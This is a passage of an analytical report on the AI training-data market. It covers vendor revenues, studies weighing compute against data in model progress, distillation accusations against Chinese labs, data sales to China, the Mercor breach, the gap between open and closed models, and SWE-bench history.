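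The figures for Surge and Scale are nearly two years old. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue closer to $1 billion, somewhat below the founder's figure for 2024. Scale's 2024 revenue is a poor guide to its present business because several developers stopped buying from it after Meta invested in it in 2025. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that Snorkel raised the $350 million in September. 姚 reports that Snorkel's revenue had grown 18-fold in a year, but gives no dollar amount.

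Investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet, especially in China. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a vendor valued at about 33 times its $30 million in orders. Mercor was valued at about ten times its annualized June revenue.

Vendors' revenue also doesn't include the work developers do themselves. OpenAI is building its own team to recruit and manage experts, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since it started. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic instead buys environments from more than a dozen companies so that competition will lower the price. They believe that OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall.

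The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic spends far more on computing. The table's figure of $8.9 billion for six months of computing and infrastructure comes from Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Revenue for the same six months was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In all of 2025, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

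Spending $1 billion a year on environments would equal about 6% of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in early 2026. The share may be higher with expert contracts and the company's own data staff included. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Depue estimates that the whole industry spends $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers, little more than a third of that projection.

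## Whether data or computation accounts for more of the gains

Developers spend far more on computing than on data, and many researchers think computing also explains more of the progress. They attribute the improvement in models to larger training runs and to a few methods that work better as runs grow. Good data matters too, but a developer with enough processors can produce much of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote down a version of this view in 2017 and called it the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he still holds it. He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at large scale, and two for numerical stability.

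Two of the seven factors are about data, so Amodei and Patel disagree less than they seem to. They differ on what the data has to cover. Patel thinks developers need expert examples in every field. Amodei compares RL tasks to the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and expects that once the range of tasks is broad enough, a model will handle tasks that nobody included. If he is right, a company gains less from owning any particular dataset than from training longer on a wide mix.

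Computing power can also stand in for data. Developers use it to rate web pages, rewrite them and generate attempts at graded tasks, and can also use it to get more out of a fixed corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes gains from training several models on the same text, combining their predictions and distilling the result. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares repeating a corpus with having a model paraphrase it. Paraphrasing worked better for small models with little data, while repetition worked better for larger models with more data. Both methods eventually stopped helping, so computing power cannot replace new text indefinitely.

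### Evidence from 809 models

The strongest numbers for the compute-first view come from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the formula

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The other terms account for the release date, the company and any remaining variation. The left side is the log-odds of the score, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to it.

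Over the period, the top score rose from 30.2% (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), while the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The regression divides the rise as follows:

| Source of the rise | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods and data | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

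Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models they studied, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance, and company effects explain 14%.

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so training the same model on ten times as much text counts as ten times the compute. Their company effect can capture gains from better datasets, but they attribute gains from larger ones to scale.

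The figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. OpenAI has not published the model's size or token count, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that comes to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that 4.8 × 10²² FLOP took about 40,000 hours on one NVIDIA H200 processor. At that speed, training GPT-4.5 would have taken nearly four years on 100,000 H200s, which is hard to believe of a model released in early 2025.

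The −1.3 in the table fits this suspicion, because GPT-4.5 performed much worse for its estimated compute than Llama 2 did. An estimate 44 times too high would produce a shortfall of that size. With the rest of the regression unchanged, correcting such an error would reduce compute's share of the rise to roughly 60%. However, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute was still the largest factor at the frontier.

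The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding the ten in its dataset made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute. The study therefore provides little evidence about the period when developers began buying RL environments in large numbers.

### Measuring an improvement by the compute it saves

To compare better data with better methods, researchers convert each into a *compute-efficiency gain*. Suppose a developer needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach 60% on a test. With a better filter for web pages, it reaches 60% with 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain is

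compute needed before ÷ compute needed after = 10²¹ ÷ (2.5 × 10²⁰) = 4

If the developer also gets ten times as much computing power, its *effective compute* rises 40-fold.

The gain may change with the size of the run. Suppose two network designs have losses that fall with compute as aC^(−α) for the old one and bC^(−β) for the new one, measured above the lowest loss any model could reach. If the old design uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with a gain of

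gain(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

With made-up values of α = 0.07 and β = 0.10, each tenfold increase in C doubles the gain. If C grows a thousandfold, the gain grows eightfold without any new discovery. Such improvements are called *scale-dependent*, and they make it hard to credit progress to methods or compute alone.

### A few methods that pay off at scale

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which changes produced that gain.

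They began with ablations on a small model, measuring the compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it 7.9-fold relative to an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Published estimates for other improvements added factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This brought the total to 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

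Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
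| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows are the scale-dependent changes, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, so that factors add instead of multiplying. The better balance between model size and training data is partly a change in data, since it corrected a 2020 rule that had led developers to enlarge their models too quickly and their corpora too slowly.

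The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates to more than 100,000 times their compute. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues altered the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The total is less stable. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in an earlier version, so the unexplained remainder has since grown from 3.2-fold to 6.5-fold.

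Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in an online discussion with readers who took the remainder as a measure of what better data had contributed. He wrote that he and his colleagues do not claim that data must account for the remainder, or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. They ran no experiments with different datasets, and the other possible explanations they list include tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in the slopes.

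The finding about scale may also partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because companies kept making runs larger. With fixed budgets, they might have found other methods.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

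The small-model experiment from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, published in September 2026, varied both the training recipe and the data. It used seven public recipes and seven public corpora from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network design, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the corpora range from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus.

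The team trained models on budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. It scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

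The team also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and modeled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus. This explained 88% of the variation, so newer data mostly helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. The other 12% came from noise and from recipes and corpora that worked unusually well or badly together.

The 12.0-fold compute saving from newer data and the 3.7-fold saving from the newer recipe overlap. If they were independent, together they would have saved about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7) instead of 15-fold. A developer who already had the newer data would gain only another factor of 1.25 from the newer recipe, while one who already had the recipe would gain a factor of about 4 from the data. Data contributes more in either order. Averaging the two orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers, credits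 data with about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The experiment is also much smaller than frontier training runs. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute in 2020. The team suspects that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Heavy filtering also leaves fewer tokens, so a long run has to repeat them many times. Many advances in model design keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that cannot show up in a small run.

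Small training runs can also understate the value of data. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only a few billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion were enough. A developer who wanted 10 trillion tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText more than 1,000 times, so the much larger size of newer corpora would matter a great deal.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with quiz questions in everyday English. Programming tests might have reversed that result. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, and the team did not test expert-written examples, newly collected sources, synthetic data as a separate ingredient, or any post-training. The experiment therefore leaves out most of what developers now pay for.

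### Why the studies seem to conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies could detect different changes. Almost all the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from switching to Transformers and from balancing model size against data. The podcast's comparison excludes both of these gains, because its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer and the team chose the best model size for every recipe. For the remaining changes to network design and training, both studies found savings of less than tenfold.

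Gundlach and colleagues judged from earlier work that better datasets save at most about threefold, while the podcast team put the saving at 12-fold. Part of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. The podcast team used test scores. Gundlach and colleagues used loss, which is hard to compare across corpora because a model best predicts text that resembles its training text.

A corpus can raise test scores without lowering the loss by much. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that, of the factors tested, the choice of pretraining data has the largest effect on how loss translates into task performance. Model size and optimizer settings had little or no effect. A study that measures only loss will therefore miss some of what data contributes.

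Pretraining loss leaves out even more. Jared Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) helps show how much this omits by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's combined capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). Some of that improvement comes from post-training data and some from extra computation, during training or while answering, but Ivanov's method does not separate them.

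Experiments with somewhat larger models suggest that both sides are partly right. Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more, and tested an addition to the Transformer called Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighboring tokens. The benefit was hard to see in earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, models with Canon layers reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens, which shows that a small experiment can miss a better design.

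The choice of corpus still mattered at that size. Allen-Zhu cites NVIDIA results for models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Those trained on NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus scored 3 points higher on average than those trained on DCLM, and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Canon layers, a change to the model's design, added 0.8 points on a similar set of tests. This comparison covers only one design change, rather than six years of them. Some of Nemotron-CC's advantage probably comes from its rewritten pages, which took computing power to produce.

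Ho weighed most of these explanations for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that better software, meaning both methods and data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that design changes could explain such a large gain, because the two models' designs are not that different.

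Ho gives weight to both scale-dependent methods and the argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but is not sure that either is enough to explain the gains. He thinks data better explains why models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He also concedes that his own 2024 estimate wrongly assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time, so it could not show an advantage from private data.

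Estimates of how much of the gains come from data still depend heavily on judgment. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient code and 8 for better data. The factor for data is the largest, but it is a guess.

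### The experiment that would decide the matter

A leading company could answer the question directly by training four models with the same compute, one for each combination of recipe (its own or a public one) and corpus (its own or the best public one). Repeating this at several sizes would show whether each gain grows or shrinks with scale. The company would then give all the models the same post-training, and repeat that stage with public tasks in place of its private ones. The tests would have to include new office tasks as well as mathematics and code.

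The compute-first view would be right if the company's recipe did almost as well on public data and the gap shrank as the training runs grew. Private data would account for much of the gains if switching to public data lowered performance as much as a tenfold cut in compute, and the loss persisted in the largest runs.

Outsiders cannot run this experiment, mainly because they don't have the private corpus or recipe. It would also be expensive. Allen-Zhu puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at about $100,000. At the same price per FLOP, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $210 million, and a set of four about $830 million.

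The companies run smaller comparisons of this kind when they choose their data, but publishing them would show competitors which data is worth imitating. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released curves of their pretraining loss over time. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that even this gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. The curves combine the effects of larger runs, better methods and better data, and nobody outside the companies can separate them.

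A university or nonprofit could run the public half. Testing two recipes on two public corpora at Allen-Zhu's scale would cost about $400,000 and would show whether the podcast's 12-fold gain holds in runs almost 5,000 times larger. It would not show how much better the private corpora are.

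## Whether a lead in private data can last

Rivals without the leading companies' private data have mostly kept up so far, although they should fall steadily behind if that data gives a large advantage. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the measure. Their developers also have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Rivals can get some of what the leaders have more cheaply. They train on the leaders' output, buy from the same vendors and hire experienced people, and they may also benefit from leaks.

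### What a model's answers reveal

In its original form, distillation requires the teacher model's probabilities. At each position in a text, the training program pushes the student model to match the teacher's whole set of predictions by minimizing

L = −Σᵥ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to it. A customer of a public service normally gets only the finished text. The student then learns which token the teacher chose, but not how likely the teacher thought the others were. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, though most people still call it distillation.

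Plain text from a stronger model is still very useful to a rival. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four things a rival can get from such a model: new training examples, step-by-step reasoning, help with cleaning data, and grades for its own model's attempts. The grades are a cheap substitute for private data because the rival can use the stronger model's judgment without hiring the experts who helped train it.

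Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its output. AIME and MATH are sets of competition problems, and GPQA is a graduate-level science test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
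| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but does little better than guessing on GPQA, probably because a small model can learn a method more easily than a large body of facts. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs across a broad range of skills several-fold, but less than tenfold.

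A follower that distills a leading model by training on its answers doesn't get the RL environments, graders or user records behind them. It often doesn't get the full reasoning either, because many US developers hide it, though users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. To become reliable at long tasks, a model usually has to practice and learn from its own mistakes, so a follower still needs environments and the compute to use them. Lambert thinks constant distillation explains much of how open models have kept up, but that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows.

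### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Mahmood described the memo in written testimony to the committee in April. Also in February, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used another 25,000, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

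| Accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | – |

Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A lab that is behind can therefore begin collecting a new model's output almost immediately, though it still has to train on that output.

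CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the first three campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this would exceed the supervised data for DeepSeek-R1, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would be only about 8 to 21 times as much, and the companies did not get equal shares. If exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's supervised data. MiniMax's total would be far larger, so distillation may have helped MiniMax a great deal and DeepSeek very little.

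Defenders of the accused companies dispute both the facts and the motives. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi K3 model. China replied that its AI sector had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). In September OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

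In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. His second point is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used fake accounts. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from network addresses and account records, but it has not published this evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

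Even complete records would not show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. CNAS explains that measuring the improvement would take two training runs, identical except for the copied data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that Chinese developers probably depend on distillation because few companies in China sell expert data and RL environments. But Chinese developers can also buy these from American vendors.

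### Buying from the same vendors

A vendor that has covered its costs can sell the same dataset or RL environment again for less, unless the first buyer pays extra for exclusivity. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarizes two investigations of this trade, by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes described standardized datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and reported that ready-made data may save Chinese developers time in testing training methods.

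Forbes reported that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year on US data companies. The figure covers data labeling in general and came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk linked nine US vendors to Chinese work, with evidence of varying strength. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

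Mercor's own figures suggest that it accounts for only a small part of vendors' sales to China. About 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). If that share held for the first half of the year, Mercor's Chinese sales were about $12 million, while Forbes's estimate implies about $250 million for all vendors. Either other vendors sell far more to China than Mercor does, or Forbes's estimate is too high.

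Purchased data can help a rival quickly. In September, Mercor reported using 1,928 expert-prepared tasks to train an open-weight Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At common prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, which a mid-sized developer could afford. Mercor has an interest in showing that its data works, and a gain on its own test may not carry over to other work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, believes that environments from Surge played a major part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 from Z.ai (Zhipu AI).

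*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that the data vendors Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer the New York Post's questions in August. By December, the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, were publicly criticizing Mercor for its Chinese sales. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed the company had Chinese customers, but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping them copy American models. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

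Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wants data vendors to choose between US government contracts and work for Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that officials can already use existing law to stop sales of training data to Chinese companies. H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April, would have the government identify and punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, but buying a dataset from a willing vendor is not that kind of extraction.

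A ban would probably slow the spread of expert data, but Chinese vendors are growing. In September one of them, UniPat, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. 硅星人Pro puts the Chinese industry six months to a year behind the American one.

### Leaks and departing staff

In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The hackers had put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, which were online for about 40 minutes. On March 30, a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, workers' personal details and recordings of interviews with experts. The group was reportedly asking $1 million for a copy. Kannegieter points out in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5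 million a day.

Kannegieter also acknowledges that outsiders do not know how much of the stolen material was training data. A terabyte of video is far less useful to a developer than a terabyte of graded tasks. The theft therefore shows that one break-in at a vendor could expose work done for several developers, but it does not show that any rival model has improved as a result.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, reportedly because it feared that its training methods had leaked, and contractors filed class-action suits. Meta had not resumed the work by July, according to 茄子. Most of Mercor's other customers stayed, and its annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June.

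Employees who change jobs carry knowledge between companies more often than hackers do. A departing researcher can remember which filters worked or what makes a good grader, even without taking any files. UniPat's founder, for example, worked on training models and preparing their data at Alibaba's Qwen before starting his company, which sells data. Rivals can also reconstruct a method from public hints. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI doubts that this spread of knowledge helps followers much more than leaders, because staff move in both directions and leaders can read everything open developers publish.

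### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 index points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scores 153.5. The uncertainty ranges are wide, 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so differences of a month or two mean little.

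Another analysis from 2026 measures, separately for each of 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. On most benchmarks, the thresholds are 5 percentage points apart. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The analysis fits smoothed trend curves to about 110 such gaps, going back to 2023. At their latest point, the curves show a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests more easily. The gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

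This method counts only the gaps that open-weight models have already closed, so it cannot show how long they will take to match today's best closed models. The difference between public and private tests is also uncertain. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and that access could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

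*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) is the latest detailed comparison. It uses different tests for each period and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began that period. For reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves in each period. But three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. They also report that the newer Kimi K3 outscores Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. The gap may be larger in real office work than on the benchmarks.

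These estimates show how quickly companies with less compute, and probably cheaper private data, can follow the leaders. They don't compare private data with public data, because Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish their models' weights but keep their training data private. Only fully open models show how good a model can be with public data.

### What public data can do on its own

Three projects have released large models along with their training data: Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center (September 2025); Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute (November 2025); and Marin, led by researchers at Stanford. The Allen Institute ran the same mathematics tests on these three models and two older open-weight models, all before post-training. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times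 the number of training tokens.

| Base model | Data | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Public | About 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 62 |
| Marin 32B | Public | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 49 |
| Apertus 70B | Public | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Private | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Private | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 62 |

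Compute doesn't explain this ranking. Apertus and Llama 3.1 were trained with the same amount, yet their scores are 22 points apart. The Apertus team had other goals for its corpus than high mathematics scores. It left out sites that had blocked AI crawlers, and about 40% of the text it used was not in English. Olmo 3 and Marin are the same size and were trained with almost the same compute, but Olmo 3 scored 13 points higher, probably in large part because the Allen Institute put more mathematics into mid-training. Olmo 3 also matched a Llama model released 16 months earlier, using public data and less than a fifth of the compute.

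Finished models show how far this goes. On GPQA, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scores about 58%, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B about 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out three months before Olmo 3, about 86%. Mertens and colleagues' regression, in which ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score corrected for guessing, gives a rough idea of how much of each gap compute explains:

| Compared with Olmo 3 | Ratio of compute | Lead expected from compute | Actual lead |
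|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 1.40 | 1.71 |

By this estimate, compute accounts for the whole gap with Qwen3 and about four fifths of the gap with GPT-5. Private data, better methods and everything else would account for the remaining fifth. The estimate is very rough, because the 0.79 comes from a different test and mostly from models that don't reason at length, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute "speculative". Olmo 3 and Qwen3-32B are also the same size, so the sixfold difference in compute comes entirely from Qwen3's extra tokens and could equally be called a difference in data.

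Fully open models also benefit from closed data. The Allen Institute used distillation for Olmo 3, so some of the text in its public datasets came from models whose own training data is not public. Without that text, the gap would probably be wider.

### Which advantages last

Skill at mathematics and coding spreads fastest, usually within about half a year. A model's answers show how to solve the problems, a program can check those answers, and much of the source material is public. Expert examples and RL environments take longer to spread if the first buyer has paid for exclusivity. But vendors want more customers, and a competitor can hire similar experts to write similar tasks. Knowledge of how to filter a corpus spreads through staff who change jobs and through projects like Olmo 3.

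User records and the output of unreleased models are much harder to get. A rival can copy a coding assistant's answers, but not the millions of corrections that programmers made to them. If these two kinds of data matter as much as Lambert and von Werra expect, the gap should widen first in work that depends on feedback from real users. Public benchmarks measure such work poorly.

A company can also stay ahead even if each of its datasets loses its value within a year, as long as it keeps replacing them. This favors companies with enough revenue to buy new data continuously. If the leaders keep adding private data while their rivals catch up with the last batch, the gap should stay steady at several months. A lasting advantage in compute would produce the same gap, so the gap alone cannot show which of the two keeps the leaders ahead.

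## Whether public benchmarks still direct progress

Most of the evidence that rivals are only months behind comes from benchmarks, so it is only as reliable as those tests. A public dataset such as ImageNet used to give every team the same training examples and the same target. Private data has largely replaced the shared examples, but people disagree about whether the shared targets still direct progress.

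Surge AI, a data vendor, says leading research teams now rely on human evaluators and leave academic benchmarks to their marketing departments. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in this view. *Futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see*, on the other hand, treats benchmark scores as still governing which research gets done. If so, much of the data that developers buy or build should resemble the tests they expect their models to face.

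### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before a programmer fixed the problem. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade its work. As in a coding RL environment, some of those tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

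Some of the original tasks were unfair because the description was vague or the tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had engineers check 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says there were 93 engineers and mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the 500 tasks had errors.

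Scores for fixing GitHub issues rose quickly at first, then slowed. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects Anthropic's own results, which start with 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus in October 2024. Leading models solved 40 to 52% of the issues in early 2025. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

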